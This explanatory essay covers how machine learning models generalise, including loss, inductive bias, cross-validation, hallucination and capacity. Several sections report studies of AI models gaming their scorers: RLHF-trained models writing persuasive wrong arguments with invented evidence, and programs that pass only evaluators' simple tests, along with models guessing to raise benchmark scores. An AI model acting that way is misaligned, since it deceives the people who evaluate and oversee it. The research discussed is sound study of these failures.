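# Performance on new inputs as the test of what a model has learned

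## What do training performance and performance on new inputs measure?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects messages labelled as spam or not spam and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so the programmer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. A match on those messages proves little, because a program that merely stored them with their labels would do just as well. Researchers therefore hold back some examples and test the program on them. Good performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), tests of prediction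 on shared data have become the dominant method for evaluating models.

*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two students who prepare for an exam using past papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets about 90% right on any paper, old or new. The first student would score 100% on an exam that reuses old questions, but might be unable to answer new ones. A machine learning model memorises in the same sense when it stores individual training examples instead of a rule that covers them.

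### Two averages

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. The Perceptron read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each reading by a coefficient, added up the results, and sorted the image into one of two classes by the sign of the sum. The coefficients were its parameters, and they changed slightly whenever it put an image in the wrong class.

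Training needs a number to make small, and that number is the loss. It measures how badly an output does with the scorer, meaning whatever turns outputs into scores. In the simplest case the scorer compares the output with a recorded answer, and a common choice of loss is the squared difference between the two. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for the input of the $i$-th training example, $y_i$ for its recorded answer and $L$ for the loss. The average loss on $n$ training examples is

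$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training performance measures the model's average loss across all the training examples.

The quantity that people usually care about is different. Examples come from some source, and a description of how often that source produces each kind of example is its distribution, $p(x,y)$. The expected loss on a fresh draw from the same source is

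$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(f(x), y)],$$

that is, the average loss the model would have over an endless stream of further examples, with common kinds counting for more than rare ones. Nobody can compute this outside toy problems, because nobody knows $p$. (As the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* remarks, anyone who did know it would have no need to learn.) What one can do is apply the first formula to a test set, a collection of examples that training never touched. The result is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by an amount that depends on the number of test examples, but on average it equals the expected loss.

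The training loss lacks this property because the training procedure selected the model for doing well on the training examples, without using the test examples.

Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as the difference between the two averages, $R(f) - \hat R(f)$, though some texts subtract the other way round. Rearranging gives $R(f) = \hat R(f) + \text{gap}$. Hardt and Recht call this identity tautological yet important, because it separates two reasons a model can do badly on new inputs. Either it never fitted the training data, or its fit does not extend to new inputs.

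All of this assumes that the training, test and future examples come from the same source. Boston University's *Generalization*, a course page, calls this assumption "the contract". The Edinburgh notes say it is usually wrong because the world changes.

### A line and a cubic

Suppose the truth is $y = 2x$, and noise pushes every recorded $y$ up or down by 1. Four observations come in: (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 5). One candidate model is the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest mean squared error on the four points, which works out as $y = 0.6 + 1.6x$. The other is a cubic,

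$$y = 1 - \tfrac{14}{3}x + 6x^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}x^3.$$

A cubic has four coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all four points, which gives it a training loss of 0. The line misses the points by 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4. The squares of these errors add up to 3.2, so its mean squared error is 0.8. The true rule misses every point by 1, so its training loss is 1, and it would rank last if judged on the training data alone.

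The expected loss depends on the source of the data, which we can specify in a toy example. Let $x$ be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let a fair coin decide whether the noise adds 1 or subtracts 1. The expected squared loss at any $x$ is the squared distance between the model and the truth, plus 1 for the noise, which no model can predict. The cubic is 1 away from the truth at all four inputs, so its expected loss is 2. The line is 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 away, so its expected loss is 1.2.

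| Model | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap | Output at x = 1.5 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −7 |
| Line | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Truth, y = 2x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The order reverses. The cubic reproduces four coin tosses along with the trend, and the next tosses will come out differently.

A single test example might not reveal this. If the fresh draw is $x = 0$ and the coin again adds 1, the cubic's loss is 0 and the line's is 0.16, even though the cubic is the worse model. Only the average loss over many draws shows the difference.

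The last two columns show inputs that this source never produces. At $x = 1.5$ both models give the correct value, 3, so testing only that input would not distinguish them. At $x = 4$ the correct value is 8, but the line gives 7 and the cubic gives −7. Both inputs are new, in that neither was in the training data, but a new input distinguishes models only if their outputs differ on it, as they do at $x = 4$.

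### What decides between rules that fit

Infinitely many curves pass through the four points, and the true one is not among them. The data alone therefore cannot determine which rule a learner ends up with. The choice also depends on the learner's inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose definition *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses, defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency can never be enough, because a learner with no bias could only repeat the cases it had already met. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* adds that having a bias does not guarantee success on new cases. At least one of the rules that fit the training data gets every new case wrong, and a learner that preferred it would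 do no better, and possibly worse, than one that declined to answer.

Which bias helps depends on the source of the data, so the example is not a case against cubics in general. The Boston University page fits polynomials to ten noisy points from a sine wave, and the cubic has the lowest test error. A straight line can't follow the curve, and a degree-nine polynomial passes through all ten points but does poorly on new ones.

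A bias can favour some functions without ruling out the others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends such soft inductive biases, which allow a very flexible model but penalise complexity. His running example is a polynomial whose loss adds to the misfit a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient on $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. On the four points, with $\gamma = 2$ and a noise variance of 1, the exact cubic has no misfit but a penalty of about 203, whereas the line has a misfit of 1.6 and a penalty of about 5.5 (leaving out a constant that both share). The line has a much lower total loss, so it is chosen even though the model allows the cubic. In Wilson's own simulations, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and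 an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on three different problems and at every size of training set. So a large number of parameters does not by itself explain poor generalisation. This matters for neural networks, some of which can fit even randomly assigned labels without error.

A neural network's representation of an input is the set of intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. Training shapes these quantities, whereas a person chooses the quantities a polynomial works with, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Hardt and Recht trace the idea of learned representations to a 1949 book by Donald Hebb, which proposed that neural networks might learn by constructing internal representations of concepts. Wilson, who thinks most of the supposed mysteries of deep learning are nothing special, still counts representation learning among its relatively distinctive features. Two models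 can produce the same outputs from different representations, and they then have the same loss, because a loss depends only on the outputs.

### Splitting the data

Besides fitting the parameters, a developer must choose settings such as the degree of a polynomial or the size of a network before training starts. The training loss cannot guide that choice, because a polynomial of higher degree can always match one of lower degree on the training data and will nearly always beat it. Developers therefore usually divide the data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set and compare the variants on the validation set. In the Edinburgh notes' example, the training error keeps falling as the degree rises, but the validation error is lowest at degree five. The winning model was probably somewhat lucky on the validation set, so the developer scores it once on the test set and reports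 that number instead. The validation error is still the better guide for choosing between models, because it indicates how each will do on new data. The same notes therefore warn against a common mistake, which is to reject the model with the lowest validation error as overfitted because its training error is lower still.

When data are scarce, cross-validation lets a developer use the same examples for both training and validation. The developer divides them into $K$ parts and trains $K$ times, leaving out a different part each time and measuring the loss on it, then averages the $K$ results. When there are as many parts as examples, this is called leave-one-out cross-validation. For the four points above, when (0, 1) is left out, the least-squares line fitted to the other three points gives about −0.3 at $x = 0$, and the quadratic through the same three points gives −7. After all four rounds,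 the mean squared error is about 2.4 for straight lines and about 35.6 for quadratics, even though the quadratics fit their training points exactly in every round.

### Three senses of "capturing a real relationship"

People often take a low expected loss as a sign that the model has "captured something real", a phrase that can mean at least three things.

It can mean predicting well, that is, having a low expected loss on further draws from the same source. Hardt and Recht open their book with the example of the astronomer Edmond Halley. In 1693 he turned records of births and deaths in Breslau into a table of the number of people alive at each age, and saw that it could be used to price life annuities. Hardt and Recht conclude that "prediction requires no physics", since the table served this purpose without explaining why people die.

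It can also mean holding under changed conditions. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of storks, whose frequency predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. New data from the same countries and period would presumably show the same association, but deliberately changing the stork population would not affect the number of births. Conditions can also change because tastes drift, or because a model is used somewhere unlike the place its training data came from. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift.

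The most demanding meaning is matching the mechanism that produces the data. For physical systems, Schölkopf and colleagues call a set of differential equations the gold standard, because they describe how the system's state changes over time. In their taxonomy, a correct mechanistic model predicts well even when someone intervenes in the system. A purely statistical model is sure to predict well only without such interventions, but it has the great advantage that it can be learned from data alone.

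Some statisticians might caution against relying too heavily on the ordering this suggests, in which achieving the highest of the three guarantees the lower two. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) explains why.

A model with the correct form still has to get its parameters from a limited and noisy sample. Shmueli splits the expected squared error on a new case into three parts: noise that no model can remove, bias from a model of the wrong form, and variance, which comes from fitting the model to one particular sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict minimises bias and variance together, and may accept a form known to be false if its predictions vary less from sample to sample. A model of the wrong form can therefore predict better than the correct one. The cubic shows how badly variance can hurt prediction. Its form is correct,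 since setting three coefficients to zero and the fourth to 2 gives exactly $y = 2x$, but four noisy points were too few to find those values.

Conversely, good prediction does not identify the mechanism. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that the same distribution of observations is compatible with several causal structures, so more samples from it cannot show which is correct without further assumptions about causes. Researchers disagree about how to supply those assumptions. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) disputes the frequent claim that statistical methods fail once the distribution shifts, arguing that the same-source assumption is common in statistics but not intrinsic to it. That seems right about statistics in general, but the ordinary test score does rely on the assumption.

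On data from its own source, the least-squares line predicts nearly as well as the true function, with an expected loss of 1.2 against 1. Under changed conditions it gets steadily worse. At $x = 4$ it is off by 1, and at $x = 100$ it predicts 160.6 when the true value is 200. The line has the same shape as the true mechanism but the wrong coefficients. Without further assumptions, no number of additional $(x, y)$ pairs from the same source would show whether changing $x$ makes $y$ change.

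## In what sense does all learning optimise for convincing outputs?

A loss depends only on a model's outputs, so a model can reach a low loss without having learned anything true. Some critics object to large language models for this reason. Such a model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each word that might come next. A program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT, a chatbot that works this way, aims to be "convincing rather than accurate".

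Hicks, Humphries and Slater take the word "bullshit" in their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call speech with only this indifference "soft bullshit". "Hard bullshit" also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound well informed. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its designers built it to produce likely continuations of a text.

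The three philosophers argue that chatbots can often be right and still be indifferent to the truth. If people write truths more often than chance would suggest, true sentences will tend to be likelier continuations, so the chatbot will also be right more often than chance. A good bluffer also says many true things, because they help to convince. As evidence, the philosophers cite invented court cases in a lawyer's brief, invented references in answers about biology, and the limited success of connecting chatbots to databases. These examples date from 2023 or earlier and don't show how often current systems fail, but the argument about aims doesn't depend on them.

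In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) agrees that a language model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth. But she argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, and that the tendency depends on how the particular model works, as it does with human speakers. A paper from July 2025, whose abstract appears in the blog post *The Bullshit as I Found It* (2026), proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth and sorts bullshit into empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading people with true statements), weasel words and unverified claims.

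### Learners that nobody accuses of bluffing

Scott Alexander gives a more forgiving account in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). At school he filled in C on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer, since a guess might earn a point and carried no penalty. Hardly any pupil would invent a whole essay on the history of the cotton gin, because the tiny chance of being right isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't hold back a language model. It starts with random parameters, so its first guesses at the next word of a text are random, and training then shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have given the right word. After trillions of words the guesses are often good, but they are still guesses. Alexander concludes that chatbots' false statements don't show an alien or broken mechanism, since people in the same position do much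 the same thing.

The point applies well beyond language models. The least-squares calculation in the previous section used four pairs of numbers and no information about whether $x$ influences $y$. The Perceptron's training rule would have worked the same way if someone had swapped all the labels. An examiner who marks only final answers gives the same mark to a pupil who solved the problem and one who copied the solution.

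Training changes a neural network's internal parameters, but it changes each one according to its effect on the loss, so how the network reaches an output makes no difference to its score. The penalties on large coefficients that Wilson recommends are a partial exception because they depend directly on the parameters, but they favour simple rules, which can still be false.

An output is convincing, in the sense used here, if the scorer rates it highly, whether or not it is true. In this sense, all learning from scored outputs optimises for convincing outputs, not only the training of language models.

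Scoring a learner on its outputs can produce abilities that the scoring criterion does not mention, not just a talent for pleasing the scorer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He adds, admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

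This weakens the philosophers' inference from what the designers built ChatGPT to do to its indifference to truth, but it does not show that ChatGPT is concerned with truth. A process that scores only outputs could produce a model that checks its statements or one that doesn't. Applying Fisher's criterion means finding out which of these a particular model is, and we cannot tell that from the training objective alone.

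### What it takes to satisfy a scorer

How worrying this is depends on the scorer. Besides recorded outcomes, texts and people, developers use programs as scorers. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and training adjusts the first so that the second makes more mistakes. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

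| Scorer | What scores well | How something false can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome, such as whether it rained | A probability that matches how often the outcome occurs | The record is wrong |
| Next word of a text | A probability that matches how often the word follows | The text says something false |
| Rival network | An image that the rival takes for a photograph | The image shows a person who never existed |
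| Human approval | An answer that the person judges correct or prefers | The person misses the mistake |
| Proof checker | A proof whose steps all obey the rules | The formal statement differs from the theorem that the author had in mind |

The criticism that learning optimises for convincing outputs fits a model trained to make images that pass for photographs exactly, because that is its whole task. It fits a model trained against a proof checker least, because a confident tone doesn't improve the score. Training on recorded outcomes is closer to the proof checker case than the word "convincing" suggests, as the usual loss for probabilities shows.

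That loss is called cross-entropy. If a model gave probability $q$ to the thing that then happened, its loss is $-\ln q$. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Suppose that, in a certain situation, A follows 70% of the time and something else follows otherwise. A model that always gives A the probability $q$ has an average loss of

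$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

For $q = 0.7$ the expected loss is 0.611. An overconfident model with $q = 0.9$ does better whenever A follows, with a loss of 0.105 instead of 0.357. But it loses 2.303 instead of 1.204 in the remaining cases, so its average is 0.765. An underconfident model with $q = 0.5$ averages 0.693. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at $q = 0.7$. The same calculation works for any frequency. Only stating the true frequency minimises the expected loss, so in this case the prediction that scores best is also the accurate one.

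Alexander therefore goes too far when he writes that training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that during this stage of training the model spreads probability over all the words that might follow, rather than committing to one. Its loss is high if it gave the actual next word a low probability. The school exam is a poor analogy because an exam normally takes one answer and ignores how sure the pupil was.

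For a language model, however, the relevant frequency is how often a continuation appears in text. Suppose 70% of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model then minimises its loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, although the capital is Canberra. This model accurately predicts what people write, but it would mislead anyone who took its most likely continuation as an answer. Cross-entropy therefore rewards accuracy about the text, not about the facts, and this part of the philosophers' charge holds even for a model that predicts text perfectly.

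### Why accurate prediction of text can still produce falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that cleaner text would not be enough to solve the problem. The paper considers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. It argues that even if this text contained no errors, a model that fits it well should be expected to generate some falsehoods.

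The simplest example Kalai and colleagues give is birthdays. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's date of birth cannot work it out. It can still predict that a date belongs at that point in the sentence. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, it correctly represents the lack of information. But a program that picks one date from that spread and prints it will almost always print a false statement, and the text does not show how small the date's probability was. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

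Their general argument converts the production of statements into a yes-or-no task. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $V$ are valid and $E$ are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Then use the language model as a classifier, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

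$$\text{error rate in generated text} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

The term $V/E$ is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date. The term $\delta$ compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training source. Minimising cross-entropy tends to keep $\delta$ small, since a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability overall could lower its loss by rescaling. The remaining term, the misclassification rate, can approach one half if nothing in the training text separates the true statements from the false ones, and the bound then approaches 1.

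A related result gives a rough estimate of how many falsehoods to expect. Statisticians use the number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how many facts the sample has missed, a method called the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

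Some models are exceptions to these results. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats texts from an error-free training set. But both are bad at predicting text, the task that pretraining scores. A model therefore makes these errors because it has learned to predict text well and the developer then uses it for a different task.

### Grading that pays for guesses

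After pretraining, developers adjust the model further, often to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because the field grades answers the way a school exam does. Most prominent tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of being right, and that a right answer scores one point and "I don't know" scores 0. If errors carry no penalty, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If an error loses one point, a guess scores $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$ on average, and the model does better to abstain. In general, with a chance $p$ of being right and a penalty $c$ for an error, the expected score of a guess is $p - c(1-p)$, which is above 0 only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 0 when errors carry no penalty and 0.5 when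 the penalty is one point.

A small penalty may not be enough to discourage guessing. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten, who sets zoology exams, deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises a student's expected score if they are more than about 23% sure, so a student who is 30% sure gains 0.09 points on average by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how tests can favour guessing. Model A says when it is unsure and never states a falsehood. Model B is the same, except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. B will outscore A on any test that doesn't penalise errors, because some of its guesses will be right, so a developer who chooses by score will choose B. They argue that adding a few special tests for falsehoods would do little as long as the main tests reward guessing, so they propose changing how the main tests score answers.

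The fault in this case lies in the rule that turns answers into points. Nobody has fooled the scorer, the recorded answers can all be correct, and the test can count every correct answer correctly. This matters for the dispute about indifference because Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is right. A model may therefore have information about its own uncertainty that the grading does not reward it for expressing. However, their account of the second stage is an argument about incentives, and comparing A with B does not measure how much of the problem the grading causes.

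### When the scorer is a person

People's judgements are important in scoring chatbots, and people can be fooled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, as we would expect when people can recognise them. The worry is about tasks where people can't easily recognise falsehoods.

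Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two such tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. A panel of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct option. In the second task a model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of unit tests, 34 on average. (A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result.)

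For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human verdicts on the programs to train on. The researchers had noticed that people checking a program usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

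They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question and could see the passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned higher pay. The evaluators approved outputs from after RLHF more often, but correctness barely rose. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only cases where the models from before and after RLHF were both wrong.

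| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the answers were harder to fault. The question-answering model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. The incorrect programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

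As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Correctness increased, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the question-answering task, the arguments became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and the evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This fits the idea that the fallible reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused the trouble.

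In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the experiment's code may account for a significant part of its findings. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims, but they have not rerun the other two. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

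The original paper's summary of the training data points in the same direction. It lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage, and the entry for the reward model that imitated verdicts omits the passage too. If the list is complete, the model could not look up the answer and the reward model could not check it, which would leave almost nothing to learn except persuasiveness. The list may be incomplete, since some of the arguments quote the passage. Either way, the percentages in the table are not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The control run came from the same project, so it cannot remove the doubt. At best, the study illustrates what can happen when a scorer cannot check the answers it scores.

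### What is left of the charge

The reply to the philosophers is correct about the training signal. No common method of training rewards truth except through some scorer, and anyone who objects to language models on that ground alone would also have to object to Halley's annuity table if a machine had fitted it. But the reply applies to all learning only because it uses "convincing" to mean "high-scoring". In that sense, a regression line is convincing if it fits the data, and learners trivially optimise for convincing outputs because a learner is a procedure for raising a score.

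Hicks, Humphries and Slater use "convincing" in a narrower sense. They mean that a text persuades a reader, and a reader can approve a false statement. Persuasion has no effect on a scorer such as a rain gauge. Their complaint is therefore best understood as a claim about particular scorers, namely text that may be false and people who may miss mistakes. The fact that all learners have scorers does not answer it. But the complaint does not apply to a language model that learns from a proof checker, or from correct answers with a suitable penalty for errors.

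The remaining complaint also limits what performance on new inputs can show. The expected loss in the previous section averages over new examples, but using it as a test assumes that the scorer is correct. If the scorer makes the same kinds of errors in training and testing, new examples will not reveal them.

In an invented case, evaluators approve 90% of correct answers from either of two models. The first model is right 60% of the time, and the evaluators approve 30% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$. The second is right 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are persuasive enough that the evaluators approve 70% of them, so its approval rate is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 80\%$. If the same evaluators marked answers to new questions from the same source, each model's approval rate would stay the same, apart from sampling error.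 The second model could therefore have a generalisation gap of zero and still be the worse model, because its ability to persuade carries over to new inputs.

Wen and colleagues collected an example of this. After RLHF, a model wrote an incorrect program that passed every test the evaluator wrote, although those tests had played no part in training. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program written for the same problem before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Whatever produced the later program, the evaluator's tests ranked the two in the wrong order, and only the full set showed this.

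A test of whether a model has learned the truth therefore needs an independent scorer as well as new inputs. This scorer must be able to catch mistakes that the first one misses, as readers without a time limit or a fuller set of unit tests can. New people aren't enough if they are as hurried as the first group and check the same things. The second scorer need not be perfect, but if it shares the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit, it will also approve the wrong answers.

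## Why can a perfect fit to the training data show so little?

Even when the scoring is free of mistakes, a perfect score on the training data can be worthless. The simplest program that gets one is a lookup table, which returns the recorded answer for any training input and guesses at random for anything else. As long as no input appears twice with different answers, its training loss is zero whatever the answers were, but it is right only half the time on new yes-or-no questions.

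We learn nothing about the data from the table's perfect score, because anyone could have predicted that score before seeing the data. A fit is evidence only if it could have failed, and in simple cases we can calculate how easily it could have failed.

### Counting the labellings

There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label ten different points on a line "yes" or "no". One very simple model picks a cut-off on the line and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and either side can be "yes". Each of the nine gaps between neighbouring points allows two labellings, and a cut-off beyond the ends gives all "yes" or all "no", so the model can produce only $9 \times 2 + 2 = 20$ labellings.

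If the labels were set by coin tosses, some cut-off would fit them perfectly in 20 cases out of 1,024, or about 2% of the time. A perfect fit by a cut-off is therefore decent evidence that the labels have something to do with position. A model that can produce all 1,024 labellings would fit any labels perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that the labels are related to position.

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings a cut-off can produce | Chance of fitting coin tosses |
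|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 0.004% |

Even the cut-off model can fit any labelling of two points. With three, it fails only when the middle label differs from both of its neighbours. The capacity of a class of models (more exactly, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 2. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable number but infinite capacity, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

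The same kind of counting connects fit with performance on new inputs. Suppose a rule is wrong on 20% of examples from the source. It gets one random example right with probability 0.8, and 50 in a row with probability $0.8^{50}$, about 0.000014. If the learner chooses among 200 rules, fixed before it sees the data, the chance that at least one rule this bad fits all 50 examples is at most 200 times as large, or about 0.3%. If it chooses among $2^{50}$ rules, the same calculation gives a bound far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that, in the general version of this result, a class of models has a guarantee that holds for every source if and only if its capacity is finite.

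### Networks that fit random labels

By this reasoning, a very large neural network's perfect fit should show little about what it has learned. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much such networks can fit. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network, which had more than a million parameters, once with the true labels and once after replacing every label with a randomly chosen class. The table gives the error percentages without penalties or other measures against overfitting.

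| Network | True labels, training error | True labels, test error | Random labels, training error | Random labels, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet | 0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Three hidden layers | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 89.5 |
| One hidden layer | 0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing among ten classes, which gives an error of 90%. This failure was not visible during training, because the same settings worked as with the true labels and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise instead of photographs. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly.

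With true labels, all four networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their test errors ranged from 14% to nearly 50%. So even when there was something to learn, the training error didn't show which networks classified new images fairly well and which got nearly half of them wrong.

The two runs in the experiment used the same network and training procedure and differed only in their labels, but the small Inception network's generalisation gap rose from 14 to 90 percentage points. Explanations of generalisation based only on the size of the network, or only on how the training procedure works, cannot explain that difference. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs, each consisting of $d$ numbers. For their CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, less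 than a tenth of the number in the networks they tested.

In the experiment, training reached functions that fit random labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this is evidence against the idea that training only ever reaches a few simple functions out of the huge number a network might be able to represent. Penalties on large parameters don't account for the good results either. With such a penalty, and with randomly cropped copies of the images added to the training data, the small Inception network's test error was 11.0%, compared with 14.3% without either. These measures helped, but they leave most of the network's success unexplained.

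The counting argument still holds, because it only describes when a perfect fit comes with a guarantee about new inputs. A learner without that guarantee can still do well on data from a particular source. Even training on random labels can be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels? (2020)* reports that it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when the network then learned a new task on fresh images. Since the labels held no information, any help must have come from what the network learned about the images.

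### The no-free-lunch theorem

If many rules fit the data, a learner's inductive bias has to decide between them. No bias is best for every problem, according to the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version for learning from labelled examples, all learners have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data, averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight.

If we hide the labels of three of the ten points and train a learner on the other seven, there are eight ways to fill in the hidden labels. Whatever the learner predicts for a hidden point, four of the eight agree with it, so averaged over all eight, it gets 1.5 of the three right. This is true of the lookup table, the cut-off model, and even a learner that finds the best cut-off and then predicts the opposite on the hidden points.

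The No Free Lunch theorem counts only errors outside the training data. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems? (2020)*, this is meant to exclude a learner's ability to reproduce its training set, which is usually not of interest and could make the results misleading.

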